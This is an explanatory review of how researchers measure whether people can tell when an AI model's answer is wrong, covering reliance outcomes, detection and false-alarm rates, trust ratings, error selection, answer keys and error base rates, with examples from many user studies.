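# Measuring whether users can tell when an AI model is wrong

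## What it means for a user to tell that an AI is wrong

In research on how people use AI, error detection means that a user correctly judges a particular answer from an AI system to be wrong. Researchers test it by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers and checking whether they judge each one correctly. The answers now usually come from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Earlier tests used simpler programs that sort images or documents.

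For example, people in the study *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) discussed reasoning questions with OpenAI's GPT-5. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. GPT-5 repeatedly said that Mount Everest would be about 0.15 mm high on a ball 57 mm across, but the correct height is about 0.04 mm.

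A user who reads that figure can accept it, reject it or check it. The wording gives little help, because LLMs present invented content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). The user could check the figure in a minute (the Earth is about 1,440 times as wide as Everest is high, and 57 mm divided by 1,440 is 0.04 mm), but people often don't check. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study of medical questions in which people with access to an AI checked facts significantly less and did worse. Many tests therefore forbid outside sources, to measure what users can tell from the answer alone.

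In the billiard ball example, GPT-5 gave a wrong figure while arguing for the correct answer to the question. A user could rightly accept the answer and still miss the error in the figure, so anyone designing such a test has to decide in advance which statement the user is judging.

### Four possible outcomes

If we leave checking aside, an answer is right or wrong and the user accepts or rejects it, so every trial ends in one of four ways. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each occurred in an experiment on used-car prices. The 240 participants had some experience buying or evaluating used cars, but none did it for a living. Each looked at 16 listings, saw whether GPT-5.1 rated the asking price as reasonable or overpriced, and then made their own decision. Three car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the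 listings so that the AI was right on exactly three quarters of them. The trials divided as follows, averaged over four versions of the interface.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (75% of trials) | Correct acceptance: 54.2% | Under-reliance: 20.8% |
| AI is wrong (25% of trials) | Over-reliance: 15.3% | Correct rejection: 9.7% |

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Reliance refers to what users do, so a user who claims to distrust the advice but follows it anyway still relies on it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, call the other two cases, following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, appropriate reliance. Their definition requires users to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Raees and Papangelis (2026) adopt it in *From Trust to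 Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments.

The shares in the table depend on how many wrong answers the researchers put in (the base rate of errors). Two other figures account for this. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the user flags as wrong, here 9.7 out of 25, or 39%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that the user flags as wrong, here 20.8 out of 75, or 28%. (With only two possible answers, rejecting the AI's answer amounts to flagging it.) A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a user who rejects every answer catches every error. The car buyers rejected more than two right answers for every wrong one, and 64% of their decisions were correct, compared with 75% if they had accepted every answer.

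Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this use of "over-reliance" leads to contradictions. If people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed it too little. Yet when researchers examine the individual trials in such experiments, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong recommendations, which the usual definition counts as following the AI too much. Guo and colleagues would say that a user over-relies only by following the AI more often than a rational person with the same information would. The objection is a good one, because accepting an answer that was very probably right is sensible even when the answer turns out to be wrong. Counting accepted errors is still common, and it does no harm as long as nobody treats a single accepted error as proof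 that the user is gullible.

### Verdict, confidence and action

A test can record a user's verdict on an answer (right or wrong), their confidence in it (the probability they give that it is right) or their action (whether they adopt it, change it or don't use it). A trust questionnaire records only the user's attitude to the system as a whole.

A user's confidence that an answer is right tells us more than a verdict of right or wrong. Two users may both call an answer wrong, one giving it a 45% chance of being right and the other 2%. But studies differ in what they ask users to rate their confidence in. For error detection, the relevant *user confidence* is the probability a user gives that the AI's answer is right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead asked people how confident they were in their own decisions, on a scale from 1 to 7. The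 average was about 5.8 when the AI's advice was correct and 5.7 when it was incorrect. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, and it is hard to interpret as a measure of detection because someone who has just rejected a wrong answer may be very sure of that decision while giving the AI's answer almost no chance of being right.

People can sometimes tell that an AI's answer is doubtful without having a better one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the probability that an LLM's answer to a four-option question was right, and then to answer the question themselves. In part of the study, the LLM's explanations varied in how sure they sounded. When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's own confidence, with "I am not sure" on the less confident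 answers, people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones better than before, but their own answers did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants chose a different answer from the LLM's, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of those questions. The car-price task can't show this problem, because rejecting one answer leaves only the other.

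Users can suspect that an AI is wrong and still follow it, even when they have an alternative. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues gave 128 students an assistant, built on the older model GPT-4.5, that argued for an assigned answer to each of five questions. On the first four questions, it argued for the wrong answer with one group and the right answer with another, and nobody told the students whether its answers were right. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the student. Students switched to its answer 89% of the time after the wrong answers and 90% of the time after the right ones. Asked afterwards to rate how often the assistant had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, the first group gave an average of 4.0 and the second 3.0. The students had apparently noticed some difference in accuracy, but it didn't affect whether they switched. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that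 the ratings may instead have merely reflected how often students had gone along with the assistant. The ratings were also of the assistant in general, which makes them weaker evidence than a judgment of the fifth answer would have been.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted plausible misinformation in an LLM's output and logged the interactions of 77 people using it for realistic tasks. One pattern that marked heavy over-reliance was hesitating over the false material and then accepting it.

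Actions reflect payoffs as well as beliefs. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know" (2026)* reports five experiments in which access to AI advice, most of it wrong, nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. Without a reward for accuracy, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it and got fewer of them right. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people followed the AI less and overrode it more often. A test that offers only "accept" and "reject" cannot record that a user would rather have suspended judgment.

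Guo and colleagues' practical reason for separating belief from decision is that errors in each call for different remedies. Users who misjudge how often the AI is right may need to see its record. If they judge this correctly but still choose badly, better incentives or an interface that makes them think before accepting the AI's answer may help.

### Discrimination, response bias and calibration

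Discrimination is how well a user's judgments separate right answers from wrong ones. Response bias is the user's tendency to accept or reject answers regardless of whether they are right. The two are easy to confuse because a change in response bias can look like better discrimination.

In the car-price experiment, for example, the plainest version showed participants only the AI's overall assessment. The fullest version added separate assessments based on the photographs and on the technical data, each with an explanation. The share of correct decisions rose from 61.8% with the plainest version to 66.9% with the fullest, but participants had become more willing to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. They accepted right advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%) and caught wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). Mishra and colleagues found that a uniform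 rise in agreement would produce almost exactly this change. It increased correct decisions because three quarters of the AI's answers were right. If half had been wrong, the same acceptance rates would have given about 56% correct decisions with either version. The fall in caught errors across the four versions was small enough to be chance, but the data show no sign of a rise.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. When a calibrated user gives answers 70%, 70% of them are right. A calibrated user can still be useless at catching errors. Someone who knew that the car-price AI was right three times in four, and gave every answer 75%, would have perfect calibration but no discrimination. A user who gives 95% to every right answer and 85% to every wrong one has perfect discrimination but is far too confident in the wrong answers. Discrimination matters more for choosing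 which of fifty answers to check, while calibration matters more for deciding whether a single answer is safe enough to act on.

### The user's ability and the model's

Users' ability to tell when a model is wrong is separate from the model's accuracy. If a model is right 95% of the time, a user who accepts every answer is also right 95% of the time but has detected no errors. Raees and Papangelis make the same point about reliance, noting that people who go along with a highly accurate system perform well but are merely complying. If a new model raises the share of correct decisions in a workplace, that increase doesn't by itself show that anyone there has become better at catching the model's mistakes.

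A user's ability to tell that a model is wrong is separate from any information the model has about its own errors. An LLM assigns probabilities to possible answers. Its *model confidence* is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer being right, which users normally never see. In an invented example from Steyvers and colleagues, a model gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.46, while a user who has read only the explanation has a confidence of 0.95 in that answer. They also measured how often confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. GPT-3.5's own confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% of the time, while the confidence of users who had read its explanations was higher about 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Results for Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o were similar. These are old models, and the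 size of the gap may well differ for current ones. The distinction still applies, because users can only use information that appears in the model's output.

Users also can't rely on a displayed confidence figure to tell whether an AI is wrong, because the figure may be inaccurate. In an experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust (2024)*, only 26% of the people who saw an overconfident AI recognised that its stated confidence was too high.

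A user's ability to tell when an AI is wrong can also vary with the question. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the opening conversations concerned questions that participants had answered with great confidence. When the assistant disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong, so they could partly tell the difference. On the final questions, for which the researchers had picked the topics each person was least sure about, this ability disappeared. In the first experiment, participants switched to right answers 76% of the time and to wrong ones 82% of the time. A detection rate measured with particular people and questions may therefore not carry over to others.

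### Where the tests come from

These tests draw on several older lines of research. Research on automation identified two opposite mistakes, relying on a system too much or too little. *Explain To Decide (2023)*, a review, describes these as misuse and disuse, alongside the terms over-reliance and under-reliance. Psychologists who study advice contributed the judge-advisor design, in which a person answers a question, hears an adviser and answers again. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decide both before and after the AI's advice. Research on metacognition, the study of how well people judge what they know, contributed ways to test whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The practice of counting the four outcomes separately comes largely from research on AI explanations. Researchers had hoped that explaining an answer would help people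 spot mistakes, but they often found, as Mishra and colleagues recount, that explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice. Overall accuracy could not reveal this, because it can rise when people accept more good advice, even if they are no better at telling good advice from bad.

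## What trust ratings measure and what they miss

Researchers often measure trust in an AI system by asking people how strongly they agree with a few statements, then adding up or averaging the answers to get a trust rating. Many of these statements come from the Trust in Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. *The Decision to Verify* adapts four items from that scale and a later short form: "AI chatbots are reliable", "AI chatbots are dependable", "AI chatbots have integrity" and "I can trust AI chatbots". People answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.4.

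*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a broader questionnaire, with ten statements about a fact-checking system and a total score between 10 and 50. Some statements concern the system's competence or honesty, some the intentions of the people who built it, and some what the user would do, such as "I would feel comfortable acting on the information given to me". Agreeing with either of the two negative statements lowers the score. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used a single statement: "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food." These two questionnaires are each about one particular system, while the one described before them is about chatbots in general, so ratings from the three aren't interchangeable.

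In *The Decision to Verify*, people who agreed with one of the questionnaire's four statements tended to agree with the others (Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of such consistency, was 0.93 out of a possible 1). This is good evidence that the four statements measure a single attitude, but it doesn't show whether that attitude is justified.

### Trust that matches the system

The usual standard for justified trust comes from Lee and See (2004). *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) summarises their definition of trust in automation as the attitude that an automated agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust should match what the system can actually do, and Lee and See call this match calibration. Too much trust leads to over-reliance and too little to under-reliance.

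Calibration has a looser meaning for trust ratings than for stated confidence, because a trust rating is not a probability that researchers can check against the share of right answers. They can test whether ratings go up when a system gets better, but they can't say whether a system that is right 80% of the time deserves a 5 or a 6 out of 7.

Even if a user's trust matched the system's capability perfectly, the user might not be able to tell which answers are wrong. Suppose Ana and Ben each see 100 answers, of which 80 are right. They give the system the same trust rating, and each accepts 80 answers.

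| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 5 | 5 |
| Answers accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Right answers accepted | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 20% |

Ana caught every error. Ben did no better than someone who rejects every fifth answer without reading it, and he would have made more correct decisions by accepting everything (80 instead of 68). Neither the trust rating nor the number of answers accepted distinguishes them. Both also appear to meet Lee and See's standard, since each accepted 80% of the answers from a system that is right 80% of the time.

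Improving the questionnaire would not fix this, because a single rating of a whole system doesn't show which 20 answers a user would reject. Ratings could still be a useful rough indicator if people who gave certain ratings also tended to be better at catching errors, but that would have to be tested.

### Ratings compared with performance

Warren and colleagues showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false, its level of certainty and two documents of evidence. The AI was right about half of the claims. Participants chose whether to use each prediction or do more research, and they filled in the trust questionnaire at the end. Those who gave higher ratings tended to have used the AI's predictions more often. The correlation was .425, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% (.425 squared) of the variation in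 how often people followed the AI.

Participants used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, so as a group they had some ability to tell the difference. But the correlation combines both cases, so it doesn't show whether the more trusting participants followed more of the right predictions, more of the wrong ones or both. It is also partly built into the questionnaire, because several of the ten statements are about whether the person would act on the system's information.

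The overall correlation of .425 is also doubtful. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, and Warren and colleagues report a negative correlation between trust and following the AI within each group (from −.17 to −.35). The groups had similar average trust ratings and followed the AI about equally often, so pooling them could not turn three negative correlations into a clearly positive one. Even with their signs reversed, the group correlations would be too small to produce .425. The overall correlation is probably positive, since that fits the paper's own description and the results of other work, but its size is uncertain.

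*The Decision to Verify* is more informative because it reports right and wrong answers separately. In its experiment, 199 people answered six difficult factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, which the researchers had set up to be right on three questions and wrong on three. Participants could search the web.

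People who trusted chatbots more were more likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was right and less likely to when it was wrong. A trust rating one standard deviation higher (a little over one point on the seven-point scale) was associated with about 1.7 times the odds of a correct answer when the chatbot was right (coefficient 0.54) and about 0.7 times the odds when it was wrong (−0.37). Over all six questions, trust had no detectable relation to accuracy (0.06).

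As in the car-price experiment, a difference in response bias would produce this pattern. The more trusting participants accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, and their odds of accepting a wrong answer rose at least as much as their odds of accepting a right one. The two effects cancelled out because half of the answers were wrong. If most answers had been right, the more trusting participants would probably have scored higher overall.

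One weakness is that participants rated their trust after the task, although the researchers treat it as a standing attitude. Some people may have trusted the chatbot less partly because they caught its errors. One participant wrote that chatbots "were mostly wrong". People may just as easily have lost trust because they mistook right answers for errors. Asking for the rating before the task as well would better test whether trust predicts error detection.

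Both of these experiments compare people with one another, but developers more often want to compare two versions of a system. Buçinca and colleagues provide the best-known warning about such comparisons. They showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right three times out of four. The 65 people in the main group saw 24 meals. For half of the meals, the explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised, and for the other half it showed four photographs of meals that the AI had classed as similar.

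| | Ingredient lists | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people trusted the AI more when it explained its answers with ingredient lists, and 63% of them preferred that version. But they caught fewer of the AI's errors with it. When the AI was right, the difference between the two kinds of explanation was small enough to be chance, and overall accuracy was about the same. A developer who chose by trust rating would have picked the version with which people missed more errors. Each person saw only about three wrong answers with each kind of explanation, but the researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

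The ratings also changed with the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people saw the same two kinds of explanation but predicted the AI's decision instead of making their own. This time they trusted the version with similar meals more (3.55 against 3.40). Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people who had to study the explanations favoured the kind that took less effort to understand. A trust rating collected in a demonstration may therefore not hold once people start using the system for their work.

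Trust ratings and performance sometimes rise together. In the meal experiment, people who saw explanations of either kind trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendations, and they also made more correct decisions (74% against 68%). But a researcher who has only the ratings can't tell whether performance improved too. Explanations can also make people trust a system more than they should. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias as when truthful ones revealed it.

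### What ratings are good for

Trust ratings are better at predicting whether people will use a system and check its answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, a browser extension recorded which pages participants opened. People with high trust in chatbots were much less likely to consult an ordinary website, and frequent chatbot users gave higher trust ratings (a correlation of .33). In the fact-checking experiment, people who trusted the AI less reported using the evidence more often (a correlation of −.29).

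Trust ratings can be useful when people don't use an accurate system. If a hospital buys such a system and its doctors ignore it, a test of error detection may show that they reject too many right answers, but it won't explain why. A questionnaire that covers the system's competence, its honesty and its developers' motives separately might help find the reason. That would only be a start, since a doctor may trust a system and still ignore it because it is slow.

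Ratings are also easy to collect. Participants can respond to four statements in a minute, and the researcher doesn't need to know whether any of the AI's answers are right. Detection tests need wrong answers, which can be hard to find. *The Decision to Verify* was meant to reuse questions that earlier AI systems had answered badly, but newer models got most of them right, so the researchers had to write five of the six questions themselves.

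Some advice can't be checked against a correct answer. Whether financial advice is good, for example, may depend on how much risk a person can tolerate and on events nobody can foresee. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, asked 285 adults in the United States to judge advice on personal finance. They wrote each recommendation in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, keeping the substance the same. Trust in the advice predicted whether people said they would feel comfortable following it more strongly than anything else the researchers measured (a standardised coefficient of .594). The study couldn't calculate a detection rate because the researchers didn't score the advice as right or wrong.

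That result is weaker evidence about adoption than it seems, because the same person rated both their trust and their willingness to follow the advice, and nobody had to act on it. Two such similar questions about the same text are likely to get similar answers. The browser records in *The Decision to Verify* are better evidence because they show what people did. Kapadia and colleagues themselves argue that financial AI should aim to help people assess the reasoning and risks behind advice, not to make the advice seem more trustworthy. Buçinca and colleagues want trust ratings to complement measures of performance, not replace them.

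### Asking users whether they can tell

A researcher could ask people whether they can tell when a system is wrong, rather than whether they trust it. This question is at least about the right ability, but the answers are still people's opinions of their own ability.

Rehman's survey shows how closely that opinion can be related to trust. In May and June 2026, 342 AI users in South Korea each rated a system of their own choosing. Three of the survey's statements covered what Rehman calls trust calibration, meaning whether people felt that their trust matched the system's performance and that they could judge when to trust it. Responses to these statements correlated at .63 with trust in the system and at .60 with how much people said they relied on it.

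This has two possible explanations. People who can tell good answers from bad ones have a reason to trust a system and use it heavily, since its mistakes won't hurt them much. Or people who trust a system may feel sure that their trust is deserved, even when it is excessive. Rehman raises the second possibility and warns that the survey measured only perceived calibration. Without a record of how often the systems were right, we can't tell from the data which explanation is correct.

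There is good reason to distrust such self-assessments, because people don't notice the errors they miss. Ben rejected 20 answers, of which only four were wrong. Unless somebody shows him the correct answers, he may believe that he caught 20 errors. Ana also rejected 20 answers, and the experience may have felt the same to her. Both could honestly agree that they can tell when the system is wrong. Someone who regularly finds out what happened, such as a programmer whose code fails to run, has a better basis for an opinion, but only about the kinds of error that come to light.

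Buçinca and colleagues saw something like this when they asked 11 people to think aloud while judging meals. Many said errors were easier to spot when the AI showed similar meals, yet they agreed with its wrong recommendations more often in that version. The group was very small and the main experiment had the opposite result, so this is weak evidence about which explanation is better. But it illustrates how a person can feel able to catch errors while accepting them. Buçinca and colleagues also cite work by Green and Chen in which people who were more confident in their performance performed worse.

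Asking about particular answers avoids the logical objection, provided that the researcher knows which answers are right, but it doesn't guarantee that people will judge them well. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants also rated how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot, and they tended to reject its answers to questions they thought were hard for it. This helped when the chatbot was wrong and hurt when it was right, and it was associated with slightly lower accuracy across all the questions. The researchers could discover that these suspicions were not much use only because each one concerned an answer they could mark as right or wrong.

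Some researchers have replaced the rating with a bet. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned whether the AI was right. The researchers chose bets over ratings partly because what people report can differ from what they do. They treat the size of the bet as a measure of trust in the AI, which isn't quite right, because it reflects participants' confidence in their own judgment. Someone who is certain that the AI is wrong should also bet the full 10 cents.

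The design records verdicts and bets separately, so the two can be compared. After ten ordinary questions, one group saw five wrong answers in a row, all with high stated confidence. Participants in this group were then warier of the system and worse at judging its answers. They bet about 5 cents on average and 78% of their verdicts were correct, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw no such run. The questions were fictional, so the AI's stated confidence was the only clue to whether an answer was right, and these participants had just seen it fail.

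## Choosing the answers, the errors and the participants

The detection rate in a test depends on which answers the researchers show, how many of those answers are wrong and who judges them, so two tests of the same AI can give very different results.

### Real errors or planted ones

Researchers can collect errors that a model made, or they can insert errors into correct answers. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* that artificial mistakes can't show how well error detection works in realistic settings. They were testing LLMs as error detectors, but the argument applies to people too. An inserted error may clash with the text around it, whereas when a model makes a mistake, the rest of its answer often fits the mistake, as with GPT-5's figure for the height of Everest on a billiard ball.

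Researchers can also choose how obvious to make planted errors. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer 54 general questions correctly and then write two false versions of each answer, one subtle and one blatant. In one case, the subtle version changed the colour white to a "pale violet hue", while the blatant version changed it to neon green and added a secret kept by space agencies. The 419 participants rated the subtle versions as less accurate than the true answers, and the blatant versions as less accurate still. The average detection rate in such a test therefore depends heavily on the mix of errors the researchers wrote.

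The main advantage of planting errors is control over which questions have them. Each question in this experiment appeared in all three versions, and different people saw different versions, so differences between questions couldn't explain why people rated the false answers lower. Such differences are harder to rule out with real errors, since models tend to fail on hard questions and people may misjudge those answers because they find the questions hard too.

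Real errors also take work to collect. Kamoi and colleagues designed three tasks that were difficult for LLMs but manageable for people, such as checking every part of a claim against a source. GPT-4 made errors in about 62% of its answers and Llama 2 in about 80%. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent 90 hours labelling 900 answers, an average of six minutes each. Both models date from 2023. Newer ones would probably need harder tasks, which are harder for people to mark.

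Even real errors may be unrepresentative, because researchers have to choose which ones to include. Steyvers and colleagues, for example, selected questions by the model's confidence. Other researchers simulate the AI instead of using a real model, as in seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

Real errors are better for testing a particular product if there are enough of them. If there aren't, a sensible compromise is to collect the few that exist and plant others of the same kind and size. Planted errors work well for comparing two interfaces, because having the same errors in both matters more than realism.

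### Establishing the correct verdict

To score a test, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. This isn't possible for every task. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of judging whether a summary includes the important content of a text, on which careful readers can disagree. Even when researchers plant an error, the model may have made other mistakes that they haven't noticed, so Nahar and colleagues checked the true versions against outside sources by hand.

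Finding the errors in a set of answers takes more than one careful reader. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot answers to medical questions, mostly about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and split them into short sections. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers marked the sections that contained errors, and GPT-5 also checked for errors. Sections on which these first-pass annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5 went to adjudicators, who were medical experts or professional fact-checkers.

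An individual first-pass annotator caught only 21% of the errors in the key based on the medical experts' verdicts and 20% of those in the key based on the fact-checkers' verdicts. The rate was low in all three groups of annotators, even though the students and AI researchers were told to find at least one source. When annotators flagged a section, they were right 87% of the time according to the medical experts' key.

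The choice of answer key greatly changed how good GPT-5 looked as an error detector. When the key was limited to sections on which all first-pass annotators agreed, only six sections contained errors. GPT-5 found five of them, but only 2% of the sections it flagged were errors according to this key. Adding the medical experts' verdicts raised that share to 90%.

The 21% figure probably understates how well the annotators did. They were told they didn't have to verify references, and they weren't marking missing information, but adjudicators counted some errors of both kinds. Adjudicators also read the comments from the annotators and GPT-5 before giving a final verdict, and a persuasive but mistaken comment could have swayed them. However, the key probably still misses some errors, because adjudicators saw only the sections that an annotator or GPT-5 had flagged, plus 35 in which the researchers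 had tried to induce an error through the prompt.

Adjudicators' judgments weren't reliable enough to treat as the truth either. When two medical experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but mostly because both nearly always said "error". Corrected for chance, their agreement was close to zero. Adjudicators mostly saw sections that had already caused disagreement, so experts would presumably agree more often on ordinary ones.

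An incomplete key lowers the scores of participants who find the errors it omits. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers are wrong but the key lists only 20 of them. Someone who flags exactly the 30 wrong answers gets a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 12.5%, because 10 of the 80 answers marked as right in the key are wrong. Existing datasets can also omit errors. Cecil and Freedman looked at sections of another medical dataset, MedExpert, that GPT-5 had flagged but the dataset's annotators had not. Medical experts judged 78% of these to contain an error, although some of the errors were trivial or outside MedExpert's intended scope.

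With long answers, it can be unclear whether participants are judging the whole answer or each part of it. First-pass annotators also rated each medical answer as a whole, and most of the longer answers they gave the top rating had at least one section with an error. If participants judge whole answers and the key lists individual errors, some apparent misses will come from participants who noticed a small error but still thought the answer was good overall.

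A sound procedure is to have at least two people independently check every answer against sources, use an LLM to suggest errors they may have missed, and send disagreements to someone with the relevant expertise. If a disagreement remains, the researchers should exclude the answer from the main analysis. They should report how many answers they excluded, because excluding disputed answers makes the test easier. After the test, they should recheck any answer they had judged correct but many participants flagged as wrong.

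### How often the AI should be wrong

In most of the experiments described so far, between a quarter and a half of the AI's answers were wrong. Nahar and colleagues made 12 of every 18 answers wrong. Many AI products are wrong much less often in ordinary use, but a test with a realistic error rate needs many answers to include enough errors.

Raising the error rate can change how people behave. The best evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a picture of a bag. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites experiments in which untrained people missed at least 40% of targets when 10% or fewer of the pictures contained one.

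*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where targets were rare (in 1% to 30% of trials) with one where they appeared in about half of the trials. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to say that there was no target, a shift in response bias of 1.8 standard deviations. Their discrimination, or ability to tell targets from other things, didn't reliably change. The true shift in response bias may be smaller, since small studies reported larger effects (a sign of publication bias) and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

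The same thing seems to happen to experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This kept cancers rare, at about 1% of cases. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer.

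| | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in healthy cases flagged was small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in missed cancers was not. All six radiologists in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. The two settings differed in other ways, so rarity may not be the whole explanation. But Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

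A test in which half of the answers are wrong may therefore overstate how many errors people catch in everyday use, and perhaps how many right answers they reject. Discrimination is more likely to carry over. It is uncertain how strongly this applies to AI answers, because reading a paragraph is a different task from searching a picture, and because the effect seems to depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. They also describe sorting tasks without feedback in which people became *more* willing to call something a target as targets became rarer. Chatbot users often don't find out whether an answer was right, so a test that tells them after each answer may create a bias they wouldn't otherwise have.

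The error rate affects how often users' suspicions are correct, even if their behavior stays the same. Suppose a user with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20% judges 400 answers.

| | Half of the answers wrong | 5% of the answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 140 of 200 | 14 of 20 |
| Right answers flagged | 40 of 200 | 76 of 380 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 78% | 16% |

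This user looks like a useful checker when half of the answers are wrong. But when 5% are wrong, about five out of six of their flags are false alarms, and in a workplace they might soon stop flagging answers.

A study that tests only whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones can show participants more errors than they would normally see. If the aim is to predict how many errors users will miss in practice, at least one group should see errors at a realistic rate, preferably including some of the same wrong answers as the other groups so that the results can be compared. An organisation that already uses an AI could instead plant known errors in normal work, as Evans and colleagues did. It would need to stop those errors from doing harm, as the researchers in the mammography study did by keeping planted cases out of all official reports.

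Practice rounds need the same care. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt to improve search for rare targets by giving people short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. A practice round full of wrong answers could likewise lead participants to catch more errors but also flag more correct answers as wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment that started with right answers instead. The supposed AI made ten correct suggestions before its first wrong one so that radiologists would find it credible.

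### What participants know about the errors

Participants who don't expect errors are closer to ordinary users, but some of them may never consider that the AI could be wrong. Warning participants about errors better shows what people can detect when they are looking for them.

Nahar and colleagues showed half of their participants a notice, modelled on ChatGPT's, that responses might contain inaccurate information. People who saw it rated the false answers as less accurate, but their ratings of the true answers did not differ significantly. The effect was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in ratings that other factors didn't explain.

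The wording of a warning matters as well as its content. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people classified images of dark and light cells with advice from an AI. When the advice was wrong, participants in the first phase made errors 29% of the time if they had been told nothing about the AI's accuracy, 20% if told it was "80% correct" and 13% if told it was "20% wrong", even though the last two descriptions are equivalent. There was no sign that the information affected performance when the advice was right.

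A stronger form of preparation is to tell people which kinds of error to look for. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists and engineers to write questions about their own papers and then judge an LLM's answers. In the first part of the session, the experts said what was wrong with each answer. In the second, they worked through a list of questions based on known types of error.

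Without the list, only one expert noticed made-up citation details, such as false authors or page numbers, and only because the LLM had got that expert's own name wrong. With the list, eight experts found such errors according to the paper's table, though only five appear in its text. The list made little difference to whether experts noticed more basic failings, since all ten had already noticed, unprompted, that the LLM had misunderstood their papers.

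The experts were judging answers about work they had written, so lack of knowledge can't explain why they missed the citations. They probably weren't checking them. But every expert used the list on a second look, when they might have found more errors even without it. A better test would give all participants a second look, but only some of them the list. It would also need an independent answer key. The experts decided what was an error, so the results can't show whether the list caused false alarms.

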